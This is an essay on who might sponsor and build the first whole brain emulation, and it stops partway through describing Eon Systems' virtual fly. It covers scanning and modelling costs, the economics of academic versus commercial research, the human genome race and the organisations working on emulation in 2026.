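# Who would build the first whole brain emulation: sponsors, head starts and secrecy

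## What an emulation requires and who might pay for it

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces how one particular brain works. Its builders would start from a detailed scan of that brain, and if they did the job well enough, the program would behave as the original person would have, with her memories and skills. Nobody has built one yet, for a human or any other animal. People who write about the subject mostly ask whether and when it will be possible, rather than who would do it first. It could be a university group on government grants, a charity or a company. The answer depends heavily on what the work consists of and what each part costs.

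### From a brain to a program

Later writers still start from the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom drew up in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote it after a May 2007 workshop there with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. In their terms, an emulation has all the relevant properties of a brain, one for one, so that its behaviour arises from the same internal causes, while a simulation has only some of those properties.

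Much depends on what counts as "relevant". A program that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the rules for processing them, but ignores the voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a scale, somewhere between the atom and the whole organ, below which detail stops mattering. They call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists. In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that the right level lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of each cell, but the question is still open.

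The process starts with a dead brain and destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its fine structure, stain it, cut it into pieces that a microscope can handle and image every piece. The workshop's consensus was that the imaging would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Software then cleans and aligns the images, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

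Before a connectome can be run as an emulation, someone has to turn it into a model of working cells by estimating how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly each neuron fires and recovers, and how all of this changes with experience. Electron microscopes show a cell's shape very well but reveal little of its chemistry, so it is unclear how much of the cell's function anyone can infer from its image. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this among their main uncertainties.

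Finally, the model needs a computer and a body. Their estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time range from 10^18 operations per second, if simulating spiking neurons is enough, to 10^25 if its chemistry must be simulated too. The body can be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated room. The emulation cannot go without one for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement in experiments showed intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

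On this view, builders would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes state, but they would not need to understand how the brain thinks. If that is right, much of the work is industrial, and money can speed up that kind of work.

In a few pages on funding, Sandberg and Bostrom sort the necessary technologies by who already has a reason to pay for them. Mass markets pay for computers and virtual reality. Microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets and niche uses, so their funding is smaller and less steady. Some tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or identifying cell types automatically, have hardly any backers outside emulation and need the most support. They suggest that major economic actors would get involved once the key technologies had been solidly demonstrated and there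 was a plausible path to profit. A firm would also want some assurance that it could own what it developed.

Who builds the first human emulation depends partly on which of the required technologies arrives last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008, increasingly complex animal emulations will appear first and everyone will see the human one coming. If it is instead the interpretation of scans or a good enough cell model, the computers will already be there, and a relatively small project could move quickly from simple brains to complex ones. A university laboratory might win that kind of race, but it would have much less chance if winning meant buying thousands of microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and the funding of large scanning facilities were most likely to slow progress.

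### How far the work has come

The emphasis has since moved to experimental data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025), names such data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Modellers lack the recordings of neural activity in living animals that they need to set the parameters of their digital cells. The shares of recorded neurons in the table below come from Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the survey, which he led.

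| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded | Working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | About 50% | Crawls in a simulated body, cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Brain in 2024; brain and nerve cord in 2026 | About 1% | Reproduces parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 mm³ out of 500 | About 2% | A piece of visual cortex, some 52,000 neurons |
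| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ out of 1.2 million | Close to 0% | All neurons in crude form, with mostly guessed wiring |

The usual example of the field's failure is the worm *C. elegans*, which still has no convincing digital version forty years after its wiring diagram appeared. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons offers the partial defence that the worm is hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second as it crawls, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. The defence is fair, but it also means that even a complete connectome of only 302 neurons leaves most of the work undone.

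Work on flies has gone better. For the first map of an adult fly's brain, volunteers and researchers from more than 76 laboratories spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the tracing software's errors, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. In September 2026 a second team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and that seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce it. It is the largest brain map to date, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* notes.

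In 2024 a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a model based on the earlier map and let the activity spread along the mapped wiring. The resulting firing patterns matched recordings from live flies reasonably well. But the modellers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and, as Schons points out, the simulated fly does not fly, socialise or learn.

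Mammal brains are far larger than a fly's. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts a mouse brain at about 28,600 times the volume of a fly's, and a human brain at another 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Other estimates of the jump from fly to mouse are as low as 6,500 times. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion human neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. This was a feat of computing, but it revealed very little about anyone's brain, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show a single cell.

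Learning is the other large gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post written with the help of a language model, treats scanning a brain and modelling how its cells work as largely separate problems. Current models mostly capture how neurons behave over milliseconds and keep synapse strengths fixed. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To work out the rules for how synapses change, researchers would have to watch individual synapses over hours and days, but the microscopes that can resolve every synapse destroy the tissue the first time they image it. The post is rough in places, but this objection looks sound, and cheaper scanning does not remove it.

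### The falling price of a mouse connectome

Estimates of the cost of mapping a brain's wiring have fallen. In 2023 the British charitable foundation Wellcome published *Scaling up connectomics*, which estimates what a map of the whole mouse brain would require. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading of the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion and, with the technology of the time, take around 100,000 person-years, some 3,000 times what the first fly brain took. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

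In his 2026 essay Schons claims that there is now a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million. He credits three advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a polymer gel, up to about twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve structures that used to require electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes, from the non-profit E11 Bio, make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins. Under the microscope neighbouring cells then show up in different colours, and software is less likely to confuse them.
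- PATHFINDER, a neural network from Google Research, has learned from thousands of verified neurons what a real one looks like and rejects implausible joins. It cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

The $100 million figure is a projection, since no one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. An 80-fold cut in Wellcome's proofreading costs would still leave roughly $90–260 million, before imaging costs. To bring the total down to $100 million, the barcodes would have to remove much of what remains, and they are at an early stage. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a pilot on part of one brain region with 18 marker proteins, which allow 262,144 combinations, far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, forecasts a hundredfold fall in cost within five years, but his plan relies on the imaged volume growing about tenfold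 every year. Later in his essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and only later ones in the tens of millions. That range seems safer to use, but it would still require costs to fall more than tenfold in three years, with nearly all of the savings coming from proofreading labour.

The estimates for humans are much less certain. Schons multiplies by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for a first human connectome. He also guesses at tens of billions of dollars for the first complete human emulation, including the connectome, by the late 2040s, which makes sense only if prices keep falling. He says the cost could be off by a factor of ten and the work could take 20 to 50 years longer. The LessWrong post estimates about $100 billion for a human scan with electron microscopes and perhaps $4 billion with an optimised version of expansion microscopy. The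 cheaper method would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish in a year.

### Sponsors and milestones

The field is tiny compared with these sums. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts funding for all basic neuroscience at about half a billion dollars a year over the past two decades. It estimates that emulating a fly or a small fish would cost in the low hundreds of millions, which a large foundation could afford. A human emulation would need funding from a government, a group of governments, or companies on the scale of those now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

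A sponsor is whoever pays for the work and directs it, and may be academic, non-profit or commercial. Academic sponsors are universities and public institutes, funded mostly by government grants. Non-profit sponsors are charities, foundations and the research organisations they fund. Commercial sponsors are companies that hope for a return. Large projects tend to combine these kinds. The male fly map came from a public laboratory in Cambridge, the University of Cambridge, two private research foundations and Google. Wellcome, a charity, funds work on vertebrate and mammalian brains at the same public laboratory through a 2024 award, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. *The mind of a mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) argued that a mouse connectome would require academic, philanthropic and corporate partners.

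To say that one of them would be "first" means little without a milestone. There are at least three that matter:

1. A complete human scan, fine enough to trace every connection. Sandberg and Bostrom count this as a useful achievement that falls well short of an emulation.
2. A sane emulation, one that thinks coherently, learns, and stays stable over time.
3. An emulation cheap enough to sell, so that running it costs less than its work is worth.

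The first emulation could come years before one that employers would pay for. The LessWrong post estimates that one human emulation at natural speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI processors, and few employers would pay for that to replace one worker. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic brain would satisfy a neuroscientist, but it would lack any particular person's job training, and it would not count as a whole brain emulation under the strict definition.

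Different sponsors could therefore reach different milestones first. A public consortium might pay for the scan and publish it, and a company might then build the product and profit from a scan it had not paid for. The outcome would depend largely on how much the company could take from open work and how much of its own work it could keep secret. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by a careers-advice charity, quotes a 2013 paper in which Eth and colleagues name whether the culture around emulation is cooperative or competitive as one of their two largest uncertainties. The economist Robin Hanson had attended the Oxford workshop, and in November 2008 he, Carl Shulman, the economist James Miller and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued over who would pay for emulation, who would profit and how long anyone could keep the methods secret.

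## How research is divided between universities, non-profits and companies

### Why firms underfund basic research

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the standard explanation of why companies spend too little on research. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer who does pay can copy it for almost nothing and resell it. Patents protect the owner only partly, because staff take what they know to other firms and because a firm can hardly use a discovery without revealing some of it.

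Basic research suffers most, since its results mainly feed into other research. In Arrow's example, a laboratory finds through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. With a good patent, it might charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, but it could hardly charge a second laboratory that uses the discovery to choose related metals to test. Emulation needs the rules for how synapses change with experience, which nobody yet has, and these look like the same kind of knowledge. A company that worked them out would help every rival that had a brain scan.

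Research can also fail, and insuring inventors against failure doesn't solve the problem, because it gives them less reason to succeed. Arrow thought the best a private economy could do was to leave research to large corporations with many projects, each small compared with the company's revenue. If a human emulation costs tens of billions of dollars, as Schons guesses, very few companies have enough revenue for it to be a small project.

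Even an inventor with perfect protection would not always capture the whole gain from an invention. If it makes a product slightly cheaper to produce, he can charge a royalty equal to the whole saving, and the product's price stays the same. If it makes the product drastically cheaper to produce, he earns more by letting the price fall and selling more, so buyers keep part of the gain. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions, and cheap emulated workers would surely count as one.

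He concluded that governments, or other bodies not run for profit, should finance research. He also saw a drawback to private funding even where it works. Existing knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it freely, so a firm that keeps its results to itself leaves them underused.

### When a line of research should pass to a firm

Arrow's argument explains why somebody should subsidise basic research, but it is less clear why the money should go to universities, since a government could pay a company to do the same work. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers an answer based on who controls the work. It assumes that the owner of an idea can protect it fully at every stage, so copying plays no part in the result.

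In their model, research is a chain of stages, and a product appears only if every stage succeeds. The variables are:

- *k*, the number of stages, and *V*, the value of the finished product.
- *p*, the chance that a stage succeeds if its scientists do the useful work.
- *α*, the chance that the scientists, once they have seen the problem, would have chosen the useful work anyway.
- *R*, the wage they could earn outside science.
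- *z*, the amount of money that would make up for having to do work they would not have chosen.

A university pays its scientists *R* and lets them choose what to work on, so the stage succeeds with probability *αp*. A firm makes them do the useful work, which raises the probability to *p*. Scientists know this when they take the job, so they ask for *R* + (1 − *α*)*z* to make up for the chance that they will dislike the work the firm assigns.

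At the last stage, the expected gain is *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z* for the firm and *αpV* − *R* for the university. The difference between them is (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*), so the firm does better whenever *pV* exceeds *z*. The same test applies at every earlier stage, with *V* replaced by the value of having reached the next one. That value is always lower further back, because more can still go wrong and more wages are still to pay. The test therefore gets harder to pass the earlier the stage. An efficient line of research starts in a university, moves to a firm at most once, and never moves back. (Short or valuable lines may belong in a firm from the start.)

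The rule holds even where a late stage is unusually difficult, because a low chance of success at that stage also lowers the value of every earlier stage. A second result is that if a chain is long enough, firms alone will never start it. The first team's wages stay the same however long the chain is, while the chance of ever collecting *V* shrinks towards zero as the chain grows.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that takes ten stages to develop and is worth $10 billion. At the last stage, salaries matter little. But if a drug that passes the first stage still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being finished, passing that stage is worth about $10 million, and it matters whether a scientist costs $100,000 a year or $200,000.

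To estimate the pay gap, Aghion and colleagues rely on the economist Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that those with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. They think this understates the advantage of universities, since some scientists would not work for a firm at any salary. They may be right, but their own condition is demanding. A university can start a line of research that no firm would take on only if *αz* exceeds *R*, which means that firms must pay more than 1/*α* times the university wage. If firms pay 25% more, academics have to choose the useful work unprompted more than 80% of the time.

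### Scanning, tracing, modelling and running

The four main stages of an emulation can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose each stage costs a university team 10 and a firm's team 20, the same ratio as in the drug example. A team that does the useful work has an even chance of success at each stage (*p* = 0.5), and academics choose that work four times in five (*α* = 0.8). A working emulation is worth 500. These figures imply a *z* of 50, so a firm should do any stage where success is worth more than 100.

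The calculation runs backwards from the product. The better result at each stage becomes the prize for the stage before it.

| Stage | Prize for success | University (0.4 × prize − 10) | Firm (0.5 × prize − 20) | Better sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 500 | 190 | 230 | Firm |
| Modelling | 230 | 82 | 95 | Firm |
| Tracing | 95 | 28 | 27.5 | University, barely |
| Scanning | 28 | 1.2 | −6 | University |

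So a university should scan and trace, and a firm should take over at modelling. A firm that had to do all four stages itself would expect a loss on the scan and never begin. But if an emulation is worth 600, the firm should take over straight after the scan, and if it is worth 1,200, the firm should do all four stages.

In practice the firm may take over earlier than it should. In the example, it would be willing to pay for the line right after the scan, because tracing under its own direction is worth 27.5 to it. The loss from taking over then is trivial, but Aghion and colleagues give an eight-stage example with a larger loss. They let each sponsor choose how many scientists to hire and make the extreme assumption that academic labour is free. The line has a 7.8% chance of reaching a product if the firm takes over at the best time, after the third stage. If it takes over after the first,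 the chance falls to 4.4%, mostly because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage.

Selling a line of research to a firm early also narrows it. Academics who stray from their original line of research sometimes start new ones, but a firm has no use for these if they are too far from a product. There is some evidence for this from mouse genetics. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) compares two kinds of engineered mice. Nobody enforced the patent on the first kind against academics, while the chemical company DuPont restricted academic use of the second until it reached an agreement with America's National Institutes of Health in 1998. After the agreement, public research using DuPont's mice rose by 47%, and the increase came from papers on subjects new to work with those mice. The comparison includes only 28 original papers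 about DuPont's mice, against 1,895 about the other kind, so the 47% figure may be imprecise.

A company can behave like a university to some extent. 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests, and in an extended version of the model, firms leave scientists more freedom at early stages, when directing them is not worth the effort. But a firm cannot commit to preserving that freedom, which shrinks as the product gets closer and directing the work becomes more profitable. Google's connectomics researchers publish their maps and methods today, but if the model is right, we can infer little from this about what Google would do with a nearly finished emulation.

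Two features of emulation fit the model badly. The first is equipment, which Aghion and colleagues leave out. If universities and firms both have to buy microscopes and computers for each stage, academics who choose to work on something else leave expensive machines idle. In the example, once equipment costs more than 30 per stage, or three times the university's wages, any prize that would attract a university would also attract a firm. A hall full of electron microscopes could easily cost more than that.

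The usual order of the work, with universities first, may also not suit emulation. The proof for that order allows the chance of success to vary between stages, but it assumes that scientists dislike being told what to do just as much at every stage. In emulation, scanning and tracing are largely industrial, while modelling still depends on discoveries that nobody knows how to schedule, so scientists may resent orders much more in modelling than in the earlier stages. If so, the efficient order could be the reverse, with a tightly managed organisation producing the scan and universities working out what it means.

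### Focused research organisations

It is unclear who would run the industrial part while there is nothing to sell. Universities are not good at such work. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, says that academic careers reward publishable results and discourage larger interdisciplinary teams, and that companies have no reason to produce something everyone may use for free.

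A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit team funded for a fixed period to build one tool or dataset for public use. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up FROs. It had launched almost a dozen by 2025, including E11 Bio, which developed the protein barcodes. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) says they looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. It estimates that science as a whole has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that such projects could fill.

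In the model's terms, a FRO directs its staff as a firm does and gives away its results as a university does. Marblestone and Gamick, who are judging their own creation, had worried that good scientists would not give up their academic freedom for this, but say that recruitment was not an obstacle. But they pay competitive salaries and still struggle to match technology companies for some posts, so their experience does not contradict the idea that scientists want compensation for taking orders.

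They say they began with fixed, quantitative milestones, like those in the contracts of America's defence research agency, but found that nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. Teams now revise their near-term goals several times a year. Some founders also struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing staff, skills that graduate schools rarely teach.

Money is a more basic weakness. FROs have trouble raising more of it halfway through, so Convergent tries to secure as much as possible at the start. A newsletter article from the Good Science Project puts the cost of a FRO at $20–100 million and calls fundraising a clear bottleneck. It proposes an alternative based on Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the contractor that built the forerunner of the internet. An organisation of that type funds itself by selling research contracts that also advance its own plans, and often needs only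 a tenth of the money up front. This works only if somebody wants to buy the intermediate results, and the organisation can easily turn into an ordinary contractor. A brain-mapping group might find buyers among neuroscientists, but I find it harder to imagine buyers for a half-finished cell model.

Someone has to maintain the tool after the funding ends. Software needs updates, reagents need a supplier and a large dataset needs servers. Marblestone and Gamick ask each team to plan for this from the beginning, and name a foundation, a public body or a company as possible permanent homes. A large project elsewhere might also absorb the tool, as they suggest could happen in brain mapping. But the first FROs were only reaching this point in 2025, so nobody knows how well the tools will survive. If a company takes one over, philanthropists will have paid for the early stages of a commercial project.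 Aghion and colleagues would recommend roughly this arrangement, though the donors may have intended something else.

The usual FRO budget is enough to develop a better way of labelling neurons, but it would not pay for a first mouse connectome, let alone anything human. Schons estimates that the mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

### The human genome race

The sequencing of the human genome, the complete order of the chemical letters in our DNA, is the closest precedent for a public project and a company racing to read out something very large in human biology. The dates below come from Heidi Williams's 2010 working paper, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, which she revised and published in a journal in 2013.

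The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence the genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and planned to release a rough draft before then. Many observers attribute these changes to Celera's arrival. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there with an incomplete sequence, while the public project continued and declared the genome complete in April 2003.

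The usual budget figures are about $3 billion for the public project and about $300 million for Celera. They are not really comparable, because the $3 billion also covered work on other organisms and years of developing the technology.

From 1996 the leading public laboratories followed the Bermuda rules and put new sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera gave academics access to its sequence for non-commercial work, but nobody could redistribute it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said his corporate customers "didn't want to wait for it".

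Celera could also use its rival's work. Its 2001 draft combined its own DNA fragments, which covered the genome about five times over, with public data equivalent to covering it almost three more times. Leading scientists in the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled the genome without this data, but Celera's scientists disputed that. The public project had no comparable access to Celera's fragments during the race. Celera's low budget and short schedule are therefore a poor guide to the money and time it would have needed on its own.

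As the theory predicts, the company arrived late, after eight years of public work, once customers were ready to pay. But it then left the last stage to the public project, which seems backwards. I think this happened because the company could sell its data before the sequence was finished. Subscribers wanted useful data early, and an almost complete draft served them well enough. The public project was also very different from the academia that Aghion and colleagues describe, in which researchers choose their own work. It was a large consortium with deadlines and a shared plan, and it could finish a dull job because its funders wanted the job finished.

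### What Celera's restrictions did to later research

Celera's control over its genes was short and ended at different times for different genes, which gave Williams an unusual chance to measure how such control affects later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 appeared first in Celera's draft and remained under its terms until the public project also sequenced them, in 2002 or 2003. Her simplest comparison is between these genes and the 2,851 others whose sequences became available in 2001.

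| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Some evidence linking the gene to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| A diagnostic test available | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences probably exaggerate the effect. Part of the public project targeted genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were on average less interesting to begin with. Williams counted the papers published about each gene before the race, and Celera's genes had fewer. After she adjusted for this, the gap in publications shrank to about 15% of the average for all genes, and the gaps in strong evidence and diagnostic tests shrank to a little over 20%. The gap in weaker evidence stayed at about 35%. From all her comparisons, she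 estimates the loss at roughly 20 to 30%.

She then made two further comparisons that avoid the problem. First, she followed the same genes over time and found that publications about a gene rose in the first year after it left Celera's control and stayed higher. Second, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 that it released in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. By 2009 the annual number of papers had become similar in both groups, but the genes released later still had fewer known links to traits. The data fit a simple account in which an extra year under Celera's terms meant a year of lost research that nobody made up afterwards.

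Academics were free to use the data, so it is not obvious why they held back. Williams suggests that the terms confused them. One scientist she spoke to was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had a different problem, since they had to reveal their idea to Celera to negotiate a licence, and Celera was developing its own products.

The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company made the public project finish sooner, that gain could outweigh the lost research on 1,682 genes. Some researchers may also have switched to other genes instead of doing less work, which would make the total loss of research smaller than the gap between the two groups of genes.

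The effect may also depend on the kind of control. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for patents on human genes and found that, on average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research. The results may differ partly because a patent is a public document, while Celera controlled access to its data. The Celera result seems more relevant to emulation, since a company could keep a scan or a cell model on its own computers and set the terms of customers' access.

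### From a sequence to a working product

The human genome is a good precedent for the first milestone, a complete scan of a human brain, because both are very large datasets that other people can use. Even for this milestone the match is imperfect. A scan good enough for emulation might contain one person's memories, which would make it hard to defend a rule that everything goes online within 24 hours.

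The comparison with the genome race mostly fails after the scan. Two teams that sequence the same stretch of DNA can compare their results letter by letter, and each side in the genome race could check the other's draft this way. To check an emulation, somebody has to run it and judge whether it thinks and learns as it should. A rival with the same scan would still lack the cell models and adjustments that made the emulation work. Celera could also sell a genome with gaps, whereas an emulation with missing parts might do nothing useful. A company would therefore have less to sell along the way and more reason to wait for others to do the early work.

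The most important difference is how long a company's advantage would last. Celera's customers knew that their subscription gave them a head start of about two years, because the public project had the money to redo every gene and intended to. A company with a working emulation would face a similar deadline only if someone was funding a public project to produce a working emulation too, rather than just a scan.

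## The organisations at work in 2026

No public body appears to have committed itself to building a working human emulation. Governments and universities pay for most of the relevant work, but they want maps and models that help neuroscience. A few small charities want emulations but can spend very little on them. The company that most prominently promises to upload people started with a $3.5 million seed round. Another company raised $500 million, but it wants to use the brain's methods in AI.

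### Public maps

FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, produced the 2024 map of an adult fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley soon used it to model feeding and grooming. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, and the model's predictions matched recordings across dozens of experiments.

The male fly map of September 2026 came from Janelia, the research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, with some computing and tracing help from Google. Tom's Hardware credited Google in its headline, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how hobbyists had connected the map to Doom, Minecraft and a rhythm game by the middle of the month. The map contributed little to most of these stunts. The rhythm game's author admitted that the system had overlearned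 a single track and hardly used its visual input. Still, the hobbyists didn't have to ask Janelia or Google for permission, or pay them.

The largest public project on a mammal is MICrONS. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for America's intelligence agencies, started it in the mid-2010s to find out whether scientists could reverse-engineer the brain to improve machine learning. Researchers from the Allen Institute for Brain Science, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton showed a mouse video clips and recorded the activity of 76,000 cells in its visual cortex. They then removed the tissue, mapped its wiring and matched the recorded activity to the map. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* (2025), the cubic millimetre of tissue contains 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.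 The consortium put the data in an online viewer in 2021 and published ten papers in April 2025.

Most of that map still needs checking. E11 Bio (2025) points out that fully tracing only about 1,500 of the neurons took years of human work and more than a million manual corrections. Some of the scientists who began analysing the data in 2019 with federal grants also started a company to help. This fits the theory that research should start in a university and pass to a firm, though only one task passed to the company and the data stayed public.

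BRAIN CONNECTS, the successor programme at America's National Institutes of Health (NIH), aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a lower-resolution map of the whole human brain. The programme will take many years, and even if it fully succeeds, its human map will not be detailed enough to reach the first milestone, a complete human scan.

Stanford's Digital Brain Project is further from emulation than it sounds. It trains a neural network to predict brain signals recorded while volunteers watch films, make memory judgments and describe what they saw. The volunteers do this first in a very strong MRI scanner, which locates activity to about a millimetre, and then in a helmet of magnetic sensors, which times it to about a millisecond.

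At that resolution, each point in the picture averages over many thousands of cells. The team hypothesises that a model trained on enough of this data could rival the detail of recordings from inside the skull. Even if that is right, the model would predict how brains in general respond, because the team pools data from many people. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will release its data and models free to researchers, with controls on access where appropriate.

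Whether a model like Stanford's could ever become an emulation depends on what counts as good enough, and scientists disagree about that. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that some researchers think recordings of brain activity would suffice, while others insist on accurate biophysics.

### Charities with small budgets

The Allen Institute is the largest non-profit in this part of the field, and it gives away its methods as well as its data. *Expansion and Mounting of Hydrogel Embedded Brain* (Javeri, Logsdon and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure the institute uses to expand brain tissue, which it developed with Janelia. The paper's licence allows anyone to use the procedure for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source.

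E11 Bio, the focused research organisation behind the protein barcodes, wants mouse connectomes to become routine. In its statement of aims (E11 Bio, 2024), it says one map would not be enough, because many questions about development and disease require comparing brains. In its 2025 post, it also describes an obstacle unrelated to proofreading. Electron microscopists cut tissue into extremely thin sections, and whenever they lose or damage some, the map breaks into disconnected chunks. E11 says nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, and a mouse brain would require doing so about 500 times. Barcodes should help with this too, since software could use them to recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap.

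Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to whole brain emulation, works on how to check an emulation's accuracy. When a model built from a scan of real tissue malfunctions, it is hard to tell which step went wrong, because nobody knows what the correct model would be. For its Brain Emulation Challenge, the foundation creates a small artificial network whose workings it knows completely and generates the images a microscope would take of it. Contestants try to recover a working network from the images, and the foundation scores their attempts against the original. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Research* compares this to ImageNet, the labelled picture collection that helped computer vision advance. The comparison is reasonable only up to a point, because ImageNet used real photographs. A method that works on artificial tissue could still fail on a mouse, where the rules governing the cells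 are unknown.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, mostly brings people together. In May 2023 it invited thirty researchers to Oxford to discuss whether a concerted effort could deliver emulations early enough to make advanced AI safer. Participants voted for the best projects, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The first prize went towards a survey of imaging methods.

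Most of the organisations that want emulations know each other's people and plans. The participants listed in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) include Hanson and Sandberg, Niccolò Zanichelli of the later *State of Brain Emulation* survey, Randal Koene of Carboncopies, Todd Huffman of E11, and Michael Andregg, who now runs Eon Systems.

### Google and Nectome

Google Research's connectomics group supplies software that others lack, including PATHFINDER. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays for open maps and, through its venture fund GV, owns part of Flourish, a private laboratory that will use similar microscopes.

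Nectome develops the chemical preservation that comes before a scan and has to keep every synapse in place from the moment of death. At the 2023 workshop, its speaker suggested that a human upload might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons's cost estimate for a first human connectome is about a thousand times higher. Aurelia Song, who leads Nectome, also co-founded Eon, whose plan for people would need this kind of preservation.

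### How Eon's fly worked

Eon Systems is a San Francisco public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In its job advertisement *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead* (2025), the company described its mission as enabling brain emulation over the next decade, starting with a digital twin of a mouse. Protocol Labs led the company's $3.5 million seed round, according to Untapped Ventures, which also invested.

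In early March 2026 Eon co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a short video on X of a virtual fly that walks across a sandbox, stops to clean its antennae and eats some banana slices. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. He called this the first embodiment of a whole brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. On 8 March Andregg, Eon's chief executive, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts reached millions of people.

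Two days later the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system is a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and software switches on the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to the FlyWire map.
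3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their firing into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
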